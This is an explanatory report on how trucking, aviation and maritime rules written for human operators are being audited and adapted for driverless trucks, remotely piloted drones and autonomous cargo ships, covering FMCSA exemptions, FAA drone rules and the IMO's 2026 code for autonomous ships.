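FMCSA considers a carrier's accident rate when rating its safety. An accident counts if someone dies, if someone needs immediate medical treatment away from the scene, or if a vehicle has "disabling damage" and a tow truck or other vehicle has to take it away. Damage is disabling if it prevents the vehicle from leaving "in its usual manner" even after simple repairs.

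If a truck with a human driver scrapes a barrier at low speed and dents a panel, the driver can inspect the damage and drive off. If the same scrape breaks an exterior sensor on a truck with nobody on board, the truck cannot drive away, so it has to be towed and the carrier has an accident on its record. Perlman and colleagues thought that this might discourage some companies from running unmanned trucks. The problem does not affect automated trucks that a person on board can drive manually, so the table shows it only for concepts F and G.

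This makes comparisons between fleets misleading, because similar collisions would count against one carrier and not the other. But FMCSA shouldn't ignore broken sensors, because a truck that cannot move may be blocking a lane, and a record of how often this happens would be useful. FMCSA could count these events separately from other accidents.

### Warning triangles

When a truck stops on the road or shoulder for anything other than a normal traffic stop, the driver must put out warning devices within ten minutes. These are usually three reflective triangles, though flares are also allowed. One triangle goes about 100 feet ahead of the truck, according to the trucking site TruckDriversUS. Perlman and colleagues flagged the duty to place the devices and the list of acceptable ones, because a truck with nobody on board has no way to set out a triangle.

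Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, asked for a five-year exemption to use flashing lights mounted on the cab. FMCSA refused in December 2024, in its notice *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). TruckDriversUS reports that the agency found the request too broad and lacking the oversight needed to guarantee safety. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, had objected that the beacons might not work well in some places, such as within 500 feet of a curve. Unlike a beacon fixed to the truck, a triangle can be placed before the bend.

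In October 2025 FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver, and it issued three more over the following year. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) covers the placement rule, the list of devices and a rule that lamps must burn steadily. The Volpe reviewers had not flagged the steady-burning rule. It becomes a barrier only when someone proposes a flashing light as the substitute, so an auditor who checks only the original task will miss it. Other carriers could use the waiver if they notified FMCSA, and Kodiak, another developer, did so, according to CCJ's *Trucking news and briefs for Thursday, April 16, 2026* (2026).

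Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. It had 109 heavy trucks at the time and expected to have more than 200 by the end of 2026, according to Truck Driver News. In a public comment quoted by CDLLife, the Texas Trucking Association argued that beacons achieve the rule's safety purpose. It also suggested that FMCSA might eventually allow beacons on all trucks.

FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) describes the conditions. The beacons must flash amber to the front and rear, have a backup power supply and come on within five minutes, together with the hazard lights. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Carriers must report to FMCSA every year, and within five days of certain accidents in which the beacons were on or should have been. Other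 companies with equivalent Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet its conditions.

The owner-operators' association objected again, this time arguing that Aurora's evidence covered too narrow a range of weather, light, traffic and roads. Other groups worried about hills and curves, and about trailers blocking the lights. FMCSA concluded that Aurora's studies and test data, combined with the conditions, showed a level of safety at least equal to that of the usual devices. Every exemption has to meet this standard. Perlman and colleagues had warned in 2018 that FMCSA might need to consider how to apply it to automated trucks.

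FMCSA also pointed out that nobody has to walk into traffic to set up a beacon. That is an advantage over triangles, but it does not answer the objection about what approaching drivers can see. Beacons can start working sooner, but triangles can give warning from further away, and which matters more probably depends on the road. The accident reports should help to settle this, if there are enough of them. The exemption does not cover ordinary trucks, so human drivers still have to walk into traffic to place triangles.

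### The pending federal rules

An exemption from the triangle rule does not affect the other rules on the Volpe list. FMCSA asked the public in 2018 and again in 2023 how it should adapt the regulations. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the agency had scheduled a proposed rule for August 2026. The proposal could change the rules on licences, drug and alcohol testing, driving, equipment, and inspection and repair. FMCSA had not published it by 3 September, when the Department of Transportation released its national strategy for automated vehicles, and the strategy included no new date.

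The strategy sets priorities up to 2030 but does not change any regulation. It leaves NHTSA responsible for the driving system, FMCSA for the companies that run the trucks, and the states for licensing and traffic law. That makes it NHTSA's job to close the largest gap found in the Volpe review, the lack of any requirement that the software drive safely, but the agency is still preparing its first request for public comment on standards for driving competence.

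The strategy also covers some of what a driver does after a crash. Firefighters who reach a driverless truck carrying hazardous materials need to know at once what is in it, and the federal agency for hazardous materials is reviewing its rules on shipping papers and emergency information. FMCSA is separately working on procedures for police, firefighters and tow-truck operators. The procedures could cover how to tell whether the driving system is still on, how to switch it off and how to reach the remote operator.

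## Aviation rules and aircraft with no pilot on board

The Volpe reviewers found no trucking rule that explicitly required a human driver. International air law, by contrast, has covered pilotless aircraft since 1944. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, prohibits flying a pilotless aircraft over a member country without that country's special authorisation. Each country also undertakes to control such flights to "obviate danger to civil aircraft".

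Article 8 leaves the conditions of that authorisation to each country. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was writing its main drone rule, a commenter argued that the Convention prevented it from letting remote pilots break rules in an emergency. The FAA (2016) replied that the Convention contained no such limit. To decide on its conditions, the FAA had to go back to its own regulations in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which were written for aircraft with crews.

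### The first sorting of the rules

The FAA commissioned Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University to audit how existing aviation rules apply to unmanned aircraft. The reviewers finished in March 2007, nine years before the Volpe Center published its review of car standards, and their report came out in September 2009. *Unmanned Aircraft System Regulation Review* (Kirk, Marshall and colleagues, 2009) sorts the sections of Title 14 into four categories. It puts 30 percent under "Clearly Applies", 16 percent under "Does not Apply", and the other 54 percent under "May Apply by Interpretation" or "Could Apply With Revision". The proportions hardly changed when the reviewers added FAA orders, guidance and technical standards.

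A requirement for a certain number of flight attendants plainly does not apply to a drone. It is less clear whether rules on aircraft engines apply to a small electric motor. Much of the uncertainty arose because Title 14 did not define an unmanned aircraft system. In February 2007, as the reviewers were finishing, the FAA announced that such a system counts as an aircraft. The announcement settled whether many of the rules applied, but not whether a drone could comply with them.

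The method had the same limitation. Kirk and colleagues took each section at face value and set aside its intent. On that reading, the duty to watch for other aircraft applies to drones because it binds "each person operating an aircraft", but the FAA later concluded that nobody operating a small drone could meet it. The label "clearly applies" can therefore cover rules that operators cannot follow as well as rules that work. The percentages also give every section equal weight, so a rule about cabin crew counts as much as one about collisions.

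The reviewers recommended developing unmanned aircraft systems that the FAA could use to test and revise its rules. The Volpe Center later did roughly this with its vehicle concepts. Other Embry-Riddle studies for the FAA started from the technology. *Technology Surveys and Regulatory Gap Analyses of UAS Sub-Systems*, by Stansbury and Wilson, describes four of these studies, which surveyed one part of a drone at a time, such as its propulsion, and then looked for gaps in the rules on that part.

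### One film company's list

Classifying drones as aircraft effectively banned their commercial use. By statute, a civil aircraft needs registration, an airworthiness certificate and a certificated pilot. According to the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015), a standard airworthiness certificate took three to five years to obtain, by which time a small drone would be out of date. A commercial pilot's certificate required 250 hours of flight time, and the training did not cover what to do when the radio link to a drone fails.

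The FAA's *Petition For Exemption Guide* tells applicants that the agency can exempt them from FAA rules but not from statutes. A statute requires the airworthiness certificate, so Congress had to act before drones could fly without one. Section 333 of a 2012 act allowed the Secretary of Transportation to decide which drones could safely do so, based on factors including their size, weight and speed, and whether they stayed within sight. Section 333 did not remove the need for a certificated pilot.

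Companies combined section 333 with ordinary exemptions. Each petition had to name the specific sections from which the company wanted relief, so it was in effect a small audit of the rules by a business they obstructed. Astraeus Aerial was the first of six film production companies that the FAA selected in 2014, and the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received* (2014) lists the provisions Astraeus named. The table below sets most of them beside substitutes that the FAA accepted for small drones, either in exemptions or in part 107. The FAA proposed part 107, its general rule for small drones, in 2015, drawing partly on its experience with exemptions, and issued it in 2016.

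| Provision | What it requires of ordinary aircraft | Substitute for small drones |
|---|---|---|
| Part 21, airworthiness certificates | Official certification of the aircraft | No certificate, in view of the drone's size, weight, speed and limited operating area |
| 61.113(a) and (b), private pilots | In general, a commercial certificate to fly for pay | A remote pilot certificate, based on a knowledge test |
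| 91.119, minimum altitudes | Generally 500 feet, or 1,000 feet over towns | A maximum altitude |
| 91.121, altimeter settings | An altimeter adjusted to local air pressure | Someone who can see the drone well enough to judge its altitude |
| 91.109, flight instruction | Dual controls | A supervisor who can take over at once, for instance from a second control station |
| 91.9(b)(2) and 91.203, documents | A flight manual and certificates on board | Records that the operator shows the FAA on request |
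| 91.405 to 91.417, maintenance | Periodic inspections, authorised repairs and logs | An inspection before each flight |
| 45.23(b), markings | Words such as "experimental" near the cabin entrance | For registration marks, the largest size that is practicable |

Most of these substitutes serve the same purpose as the original rule. For example, a second control station does for a student drone pilot what dual controls do in a training aircraft. The altitude rule is an exception because its substitute sets a maximum height instead of a minimum. Astraeus Aerial's *Explanation of Purpose for License* (2014) notes that the exemption required the company to stay below a certain height. A minimum altitude protects people on the ground, while a maximum keeps a drone away from the aircraft above it. People on the ground still needed some protection, and the 2015 proposal prohibited flights over anyone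 not involved.

Astraeus asked in August 2016 to extend its exemption, and the FAA granted relief from a different list of rules. The list no longer included the rules on documents, markings, dual controls and pre-flight preparation, perhaps because the FAA had decided that a drone company could comply with them or did not need to. The altitude relief now covered only the paragraph on uncongested areas. The FAA also added to the list rules on medical certificates and on recreational and sport pilots, which suggests that it had begun to accept lesser qualifications.

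The FAA used the Astraeus grant as a precedent for others, and its *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 authorisations. This was a slow way to change the rules. Drone companies had to petition one by one, whereas other carriers can join the truck warning-triangle exemption by notifying FMCSA. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Bridging the Gap Sustaining UAS Progress While Pursuing a Regulatory Framework* (2023) called regulation "by exemption, deviation, and waiver" unsustainable. Congress replaced section 333 with a similar provision in 2018. Ten years after Astraeus, an exemption that the FAA (2024) granted under the new provision still covers rules on minimum altitudes, altimeters, fuel reserves and maintenance.

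Neither Astraeus list includes section 91.113(b), the duty to see and avoid other aircraft, although the FAA considered it the main operating rule that drones could not meet. An audit based on petitions can miss a rule like this because it includes only what the petitioners ask for.

### Eyes in a cockpit

Section 91.113(b) requires each person operating an aircraft to stay vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". It does not mention a cockpit or a window. The FAA adopted it in 1968 by combining two older rules, one of which was meant to address "preoccupation by the pilot with cockpit duties". From this history, the FAA concluded that the drafters had pictured a pilot on board. In its view, the rule requires the perspective of someone inside the moving aircraft, so a person on the ground cannot comply.

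A year later, NHTSA's letter to Google set aside an assumption of a human operator that was in the rules' text, whereas the FAA had enforced one that it found only in the history. The FAA had a practical reason to be strict, because it did not think anything available in 2015 could do the pilot's job. Equipment that picks up signals from other aircraft's transponders had greatly reduced collisions between crewed aircraft, but it was too large and heavy for a drone weighing less than 55 pounds.

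Cameras were light enough for drones to carry, and many companies wanted to use them. The delivery company UPS pointed out that hobbyists had flown by camera safely for years, and the drone maker DJI thought existing technology was better than a human observer at tracking a drone's orientation. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, argued that an onboard camera could not replace direct observation.

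The FAA sided with the pilots, mainly because of peripheral vision, which pilots use to notice other aircraft. Human vision covers nearly 180 degrees and detects movement across all of it. A narrow camera lens covered at most 30 degrees horizontally and 10 vertically. A wide lens covers more but shows less detail, so another aircraft has to come closer before the remote pilot can make it out. The FAA judged that a camera that turns from side to side was much worse than peripheral vision. A sharper picture needs more radio bandwidth, which can make the video more prone to interference. The FAA acknowledged that the technology was improving quickly, but it had no validated data on how good a camera would have to be.

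Part 107 therefore still relies on human eyesight, but from the ground. The remote pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight without any aid except glasses or contact lenses. The person watching must track the drone's position and direction, look out for other aircraft, and make sure the drone endangers nobody. A visual observer can do the watching, but a company cannot extend a flight by posting observers along the route, because the pilot must still be close enough to see the drone. The drone must also give way to all other aircraft. The FAA explained in 2015 that the pilot of a crewed aircraft may have trouble seeing something so small.

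It is debatable whether watching a drone from the ground is equivalent to a pilot looking out of a window. The Professional Helicopter Pilots Association doubted that the unaided eye was good enough, and an airline trade group questioned whether people on the ground could recognise a potential collision. The FAA answered that someone on the ground often has the better view, because no fuselage is in the way and the sky is visible on every side of the drone. That is a fair point about what the person can see, but a weaker one about how well they can judge the distance and speed of a small object overhead. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society suggested a scientific study of how well observers estimate altitude and airspeed. The FAA seems to have demanded more evidence from supporters of cameras than from supporters of eyesight.

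The FAA made up for some of this uncertainty by limiting where and how drones fly. Part 107 restricts them to low altitudes and good visibility and keeps them away from busy airspace, so they are unlikely to meet fast aircraft. It also allows the FAA to waive the line-of-sight requirement for a company that can show its flights are safe.

### What else the pilot did

The FAA also had to decide what to call the person on the ground. In 2015 it proposed "operator", to emphasise that the person was not on board. Several commenters objected that an "operator" in aviation is usually a business, so the final rule uses "remote pilot in command". The remote pilot has final authority over the flight and is responsible for its safety, much like the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft. The same naming problem arises for remote operators of ships.

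In an emergency, the pilot of a crewed aircraft may break any rule as far as necessary. The FAA's 2015 proposal withheld this power from drone operators, reasoning that they could simply land. Commenters described cases where landing would be the wrong choice, such as when a drone has to climb above the altitude limit to avoid a crewed aircraft. The FAA agreed, adding that a drone cannot safely descend if another aircraft is approaching from below, and gave remote pilots the same power. Drone companies had an interest in reporting this gap, since their pilots would otherwise have had to choose between breaking a rule and causing a crash.

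Another loophole arises because a remote pilot, unlike a pilot on board, loses direct control of the drone if the radio link fails. Part 107 requires the remote pilot to ensure in advance that a drone that loses its link will not be an undue hazard to other aircraft or to people and property on the ground.

Schertz Aerial Services, an aviation company, and the Air Line Pilots Association argued that drone pilots should need a commercial pilot's certificate. Schertz pointed out that drone pilots do not risk their own lives. The FAA refused because training in crewed aircraft teaches people to take off and land from a cockpit, which drone pilots never do, and may not teach them to keep a drone in sight or respond to a lost link. This addresses pilots' skill but not their motive to fly safely. The rule's closest substitute for personal risk is a duty to put human life first, and the FAA expects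 remote pilots to sacrifice a drone that begins to endanger anyone.

### Flying beyond sight

Having to keep a drone within sight seriously restricts its use for inspecting long pipelines or delivering parcels. In August 2025 the FAA proposed part 108, which would permit routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access.

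Part 108 would also shift the rules from individual remote pilots, whom part 107 addresses, to organisations, according to a comparison by AirData, a drone software company. It would cover much heavier aircraft, up to 1,320 pounds. Somebody in the organisation would still need the authority to bring a drone down in an emergency. In 2016 the FAA refused to drop the pilot certificate requirement because a statute requires a certificate for any individual who navigates an aircraft. That statute becomes harder to apply as computers handle more of the flight, because it is less clear which individual, if any, is navigating.

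The most contested part of the proposal, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), is which aircraft must give way. Drones always give way under part 107, but under part 108 some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and those flying over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

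This replaces the assumption that pilots can see other aircraft with the assumption that aircraft transmit their position. A drone with no one watching it can easily detect an aircraft that transmits its position, but may miss one that does not. The proposal therefore makes an aircraft that isn't transmitting responsible for avoiding the drone. Its pilot would have to see the drone first, and in 2015 the FAA cited the difficulty of seeing small drones as a reason they should always yield. A 1,320-pound drone would be easier to see, but part 108 also covers smaller ones. Fitting every crewed aircraft with a transmitter would solve much of the problem, but owners who have so far relied on sight would have to pay for it.

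Groups representing crewed aviation took an early interest in the proposal. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) surveyed its members about their concerns in September 2025. The NBAA (2025) later reported that the FAA had reopened public comments after "diverse feedback on key technical and safety issues". The January 2026 comment period was specifically about right of way and electronic visibility. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since identified gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

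The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that President Trump had set by executive order. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 10 July. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the contents were not yet public. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. Until the rule takes effect, most commercial drone companies need a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight.

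## The review of maritime treaties for autonomous ships

The FAA could write its drone rules alone because it regulates American airspace. Cargo ships trade between countries, so governments agree on most ship safety rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Each ship's flag state, the country that registers it, then applies those rules.

Crews live on board for weeks or months, and the treaties give them many duties besides steering, such as keeping watch, fighting fires, securing cargo and rescuing strangers. In the preamble to their 2026 code for autonomous ships, IMO member states acknowledged that earlier instruments presume a ship with "at least a required minimum level of manning on board" (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, 2026).

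In 2017 the member states began a rule audit to find out what would happen to these duties on a ship with a smaller crew or none. They called it a regulatory scoping exercise and divided it among three committees. The Maritime Safety Committee finished reviewing the safety treaties in May 2021. The Legal Committee finished reviewing the liability treaties that July, and the Facilitation Committee finished reviewing the treaty on port formalities in 2022.

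### Four degrees of autonomy

The safety committee tested the rules against four degrees of autonomy. At degree one, the crew on board operates the ship, and some automated functions may at times run unsupervised while seafarers stand ready to take over. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers on board can take control. At degree three, people elsewhere also control the ship, but no seafarers are on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself. A ship can move between degrees during a voyage.

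The degrees do not form a single scale, because they measure two different things. Degrees one to three differ mainly in where the people are, while degree four depends on who or what makes the decisions. Its definition leaves out whether anyone is on board, so a ship that navigates itself while its crew sleeps could arguably be at degree one or degree four. Degree one is also very broad, covering a ship with an autopilot and an officer on watch on the bridge, and perhaps one whose bridge is empty for part of the night. A watchkeeping rule that the first ship meets without difficulty could stop the second from sailing.

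During the review, IACS (2021), the association of classification societies that survey ships, sent the committee comments on the four degrees of autonomy and on the draft list of common gaps. The committee kept the degrees until it finished the review, and IMO then still expected a future code to be "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy".

The 2026 code replaces the four degrees of autonomy with a description of each function. The owner has to set out which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which people or software perform and supervise them, and where those people are. An engine room might run itself while an officer on the bridge steers. An auditor learns much more from this description than from a degree, but auditing a treaty in advance is harder because there are no longer just four cases to test.

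### How the reviewers coded each rule

Member states in the IMO's exercise volunteered to review particular treaties. They went through each one provision by provision, considered every degree of autonomy separately, and posted their results for other governments and international organisations to comment on. The Volpe Center's four trucking reviewers had each read the whole text, whereas the IMO's treaties were divided among countries, so consistency between the reviews probably depended a good deal on the comments.

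In the first step, the volunteers gave each provision a letter:

- A: it applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- B: it applies, does not prevent them from operating, and needs no action.
- C: it applies and does not prevent them from operating, but may need amending or clarifying, or may contain gaps.
- D: it does not apply.

In the second step, they chose the best remedy. The options were to interpret the provision or use any equivalence the treaty already allowed, amend the treaty, develop a new instrument, or do nothing.

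Embry-Riddle's categories for aviation rules, such as "Could Apply With Revision", had combined the problem with its solution. The IMO separated the two steps, so its reviewers could agree that a rule was a barrier while still disagreeing about what to do. The scheme's weakness is that the letter C covers both a rule with one awkward word and a rule that leaves out something important. A count of the letters would therefore show roughly how many barriers there were, but not how many loopholes.

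### A look-out and a watch

Two rules show how the scheme works. The letters given for them here illustrate the definitions and are not the committee's official codes.

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". At degree one, with an officer on the bridge, the rule gets a B. At degree three, a remote operator watches camera images and listens through microphones. The rule doesn't clearly forbid that, but it's unclear whether looking at a screen counts as "sight", so C seems right. At degree four, there may be nobody watching. Reviewers who think only people can see and hear would have to choose A, while those who think the rule is about obtaining information could stay with C.

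The quickest remedy would be to interpret the look-out rule by its stated purpose, a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. The IMO could then accept any sensors that make an equally full appraisal possible, an approach called functional equivalence. The obstacle is the phrase "as well as", which requires sight and hearing in addition to radar and other equipment. An amendment would remove the doubt, but the collision regulations apply to yachts and tankers alike, and looser wording might encourage human officers to leave the look-out to a camera. A new instrument could set standards for the sensors but could not override the treaty.

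The watch rule in the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW) requires the officer in charge of the navigational watch to be "physically present on the navigating bridge or in a directly associated location", such as the chartroom. An officer ashore is in neither place, so the rule looks like a plain A at degree three.

However, STCW applies only to seafarers serving on board, and the committee left open whether a remote operator could count as a seafarer. If not, the watch rule applies to nobody at degree three, and its letter changes from A to D, "does not apply". This would turn a barrier into a loophole, because the requirements that the person on watch be trained, certified and rested would lapse along with the requirement to be on the bridge. The trucking licence rule lapses in much the same way when no "person" is operating the truck.

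Under the 2026 code's interpretation of the watch rule, a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as a location "directly associated" with the bridge. This is a generous reading, since an officer in another country cannot reach the bridge windows in seconds, as one in the chartroom can.

The code is less definite about the look-out. It requires autonomous ships to comply with the collision regulations and their navigation systems to maintain adequate "situational awareness", but it does not settle whether cameras satisfy Rule 5's requirement of a look-out by sight. It also sets no numerical standard for camera performance, whereas the FAA compared fields of view in degrees when it decided against cameras on drones. A flag state cannot simply exempt a ship from Rule 5, because the collision regulations allow special arrangements mainly for lights, shapes and sound signals.

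### Eleven gaps and one instrument

The same problems recurred across treaties, and the safety committee grouped them into eleven common gaps. It gave four high priority because they needed a policy decision before anyone could redraft the rules. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes most of the others, such as rules that require manual operations or action by personnel. The table lists all eleven, starting with the four priorities, with one relevant feature of the 2026 code for each.

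| Common gap | Treatment in the 2026 code |
|---|---|
| Terminology | 44 definitions, including one of an autonomous ship |
| Meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" | A human master for every ship, on board or ashore |
| Remote control stations and centres | A separate certificate for each ship that a centre operates |
| Whether a remote operator is a seafarer | Qualifications at least equal to a seafarer's, but no ruling on status |
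| Manual operations and alarms on the bridge | Alerts go to the operator in charge of the task, and the master always receives them |
| Actions by personnel, such as firefighting and maintenance | Crew or remote operators can control each active fire-protection system |
| Certificates and manuals on board | The safety certificate stays on board, and the remote centre has access to the ship's documents |
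| Connectivity and cybersecurity | The link keeps its capacity after any single failure |
| Watchkeeping | Remote operators may keep watch from a centre, or share it with the crew |
| Search and rescue | A rescue plan for each ship, and equipment that people can use without a crew |
| Information needed on board for safe operation | Navigation data in machine-readable form |

As the fourth row shows, the code applies some of the rules for seafarers to remote operators but never calls them seafarers. They need a seafarer's qualifications, and a flag state may count their time in the centre as sea service when they renew a certificate. The code also extends rest requirements to them, which the Volpe reviewers could not do for supervisors under the trucking limits on hours of service. But it defines "onboard crew" as people physically on board. The distinction may matter outside the IMO, because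 the main treaty on seafarers' pay and working conditions protects people who work on board a ship.

The committee preferred a single new instrument to amending the treaties one at a time, partly because separate amendments might contradict each other. For example, the same person in a control room could be the master under one treaty and only an employee under another. The committee was also concerned that piecemeal changes would make it unclear how the existing rules applied to conventional ships, which make up nearly all of the world's fleet.

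The proposal came from a working group that met from 6 to 12 May 2021 (IMO, *Report of the Working Group*, 2021). The committee accepted it by consensus, according to Haikkola's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee Gives New Guidance for Vessel Autonomy* (2021). Agreement was perhaps easier because the proposal postponed the hardest decisions. Countries could support having one document define "master" without first settling the definition.

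### Liability and port papers

The Legal Committee, by contrast, found that its treaties could accommodate autonomous ships without major changes or a new instrument, although some might need interpretation or amendment. The treaties reviewed included those on oil pollution, nuclear cargo, limits on liability, salvage, wreck removal and unlawful acts against shipping, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

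Many of these treaties are easier to adapt because they determine who pays for damage. Under the main treaty on oil pollution from tankers, for example, the registered owner is generally liable for a spill whether or not anyone was at fault. Victims don't have to show that a sailor made a mistake, so whether the ship had a crew makes little difference to their claims.

The treaty on unlawful acts fits autonomous ships less well. One of its offences is seizing a ship by force, threats or other intimidation. A hijacker used to have to deal with the crew, but a hacker who diverts an empty ship may not have used force or frightened anyone, at least in the sense the drafters probably had in mind. Other offences in the treaty might still apply, such as endangering a ship by communicating false information.

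The Facilitation Committee reviewed the treaty that standardises the papers ports ask for, such as crew lists and cargo declarations. For a ship with no crew, an empty crew list is simple enough, provided someone has authority to submit it. Stowaways are a harder problem, because the treaty calls for the ship to look after their health and safety and give them food and accommodation. Without a crew, there is nobody on board to do that, and possibly nobody knows that the stowaway is there.

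All three reviews encountered the question of who the master was. The committees therefore set up a joint working group, and IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* records that the group used the results of all three reviews. IMO (2022) also reports that the Legal Committee wanted the human element considered and autonomous ships kept within the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. That convention requires each flag state to put its ships "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications. The IMO cannot amend the convention because it is not an IMO treaty. This limited what any code could do about the master. In March 2025 the Legal Committee revised its timetable to match the safety committee's, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112), 24* (2025).

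### A code built from goals

The safety committee adopted its code in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. It covers cargo ships, but not passenger ships or warships, and it applies only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The ship's technology must also support or replace work that the crew would otherwise do, so a high level of automation is not enough by itself.

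The chapters on particular functions are goal-based. Each states a goal, the functional requirements that serve it and, in most cases, the expected performance. The goal of the fire chapter is that fire-safety systems are effective. One requirement is a means to detect, confirm and locate a fire, and the expected performance includes keeping detection independent of confirmation. On a conventional ship, someone can confirm an alarm by going to look. The drafters noticed that this check would disappear with the crew, so they wrote it into the code. The museum would have to do the same for the smell of smoke.

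Throughout the code, the benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship. The applicant and the flag state agree how to measure this for each ship, using a risk assessment and a description of how the ship will operate. Flag states can therefore approve very different designs under one code, but two flag states could also accept different evidence for similar ships, and owners can choose where to register.

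Each ship also needs its own regulatory gap analysis, which lists the rules from which the ship deviates and the alternative the flag state has authorised for each. The analysis becomes part of the record attached to the safety certificate. The IMO has in effect made the rule audit a routine part of approving a ship. An audit of one ship can be more precise than an audit of four degrees of autonomy, because the reviewers know who is on board and what the software does. But the analysis is organised around authorised deviations, so it is better for recording barriers than for finding duties that nobody wrote down.

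### The master ashore

The IMO has decided that software cannot be the master of a ship, although NHTSA told Google that software could be the driver of a car. The IMO's code for autonomous ships defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, so a computer may steer. But every ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene.

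The master may work from a remote operations centre unless there are "crew or persons on board", in which case the master should be on the ship too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to become familiar with the ship before taking over.

The code does not limit how many ships one master may have, and it clearly provides for one centre running several. Such a centre needs a separate manning document for each ship and an overall plan for sharing out the watches, and its screens must be able to sort alerts by ship. If a centre approved to control one ship adds another, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind that approval. None of these provisions expressly allows or forbids a single master for five ships.

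Other provisions limit how many ships one master can command in practice. In an emergency, the operators, "including the master", should be able to take control until it ends. A master with two ships in trouble would have to neglect one or hand it to a colleague, who would need time to understand the situation. Flag states will have to decide how likely it is that two ships will be in trouble at once. Engine faults on different ships may be independent, but a storm, a cyberattack or a bad software update could affect the whole fleet at the same time.

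The master's independence may also be harder to preserve ashore. The code keeps the master's overriding authority, which lets a captain refuse to sail into a storm whatever the company wants. A master at sea has a personal reason to use that authority, because they could drown. A master in the company's control room doesn't face that danger but risks a reprimand for refusing.

### How autonomous a ship may be

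Under specified conditions, a navigation system can steer, avoid collisions and plan the voyage without human intervention. The master must still approve the plan and any change to it, and the system should alert the master when circumstances call for departing from it. Crew or remote operators should always be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions, and the means of overriding the navigation system should be independent of it. The drafters' stated reason is that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations".

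So the code permits much of what degree four describes, but only if people are ready to take over. This is difficult to guarantee on a ship with nobody on board, because people can take over only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the ship should enter a fallback state, a condition planned and tested in advance to avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. During that time, the master is responsible for a ship that he or she may be unable to control. The same is true of a remote pilot whose drone loses its link.

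Software also has to follow collision regulations that rely on human judgement. These regulations hold people responsible for neglecting any precaution that the "ordinary practice of seamen" may require. Officers and courts have worked out what that phrase means over generations, and a test programme can check only part of it. The code requires simulations and full-scale trials but does not indicate how many are enough.

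### Rescue by an empty ship

The main treaty on safety at sea requires a ship's master who learns that people are in distress to go to their assistance, if the ship is in a position to help. This rule is hard to code at degree three. A remote master can receive the distress call and change course, but an empty ship may have nobody to lower a ladder or pull a swimmer from the water, so its owner could argue that it is never in a position to help. The rule would then neither prevent nor require anything. If empty ships became common on a remote route, people on other vessels there would lose much of their protection without anyone having broken the law.

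The code is meant to close this loophole. Each ship should have a plan that enables the master to help, and rescue equipment that people can use safely with no crew present. Anyone who gets on board should have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote centre. These measures would help people in a working lifeboat a lot, but would do much less for someone unconscious in the water.

Two other provisions weaken the chapter. The first lets a flag state agree to waive any of the chapters on particular functions, including this one, depending on how the ship will operate. The treaty duty would remain, but a ship built without the equipment could do little to fulfil it. Under the second, the master should be on board whenever "persons" are. Taken literally, this would put an uncrewed ship in breach whenever it rescued someone, because it would then have people on board and its master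 ashore. The drafters presumably had crew and visiting technicians in mind, and could fix this by adding an exception.

### From guidance to law

For now, the code is voluntary for governments, and its provisions generally use "should" where a binding instrument would use "shall". The existing treaties remain binding, so an owner who follows the code may still need the flag state to grant an exemption or accept an equivalent. Either should appear on the ship's ordinary safety certificates.

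The IMO plans to make a version of the code mandatory through a new chapter of the treaty on safety at sea. Before that, it will collect data from autonomous ships and produce reports, while its other committees and sub-committees review the text. The early evidence will come from governments and owners willing to try the technology, so it may cover calm, well-planned routes better than neglected ships in bad weather.

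Under the road map, the mandatory code is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, fifteen years after the audit began. The IMO could change that date after a scheduled assessment of whether the code is mature enough.

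## The British review of driving law and who answers for offences

Under the IMO's code, even an uncrewed ship has a human master who is responsible for it. Traffic law similarly relies on the driver, mainly by threatening punishment. Drivers who speed can be fined, given penalty points and eventually disqualified, and drivers who kill people sometimes go to prison. The threat depends on a person choosing how the car moves and wanting to avoid the penalty. When software drives, the person in the driving seat may not be making those choices.

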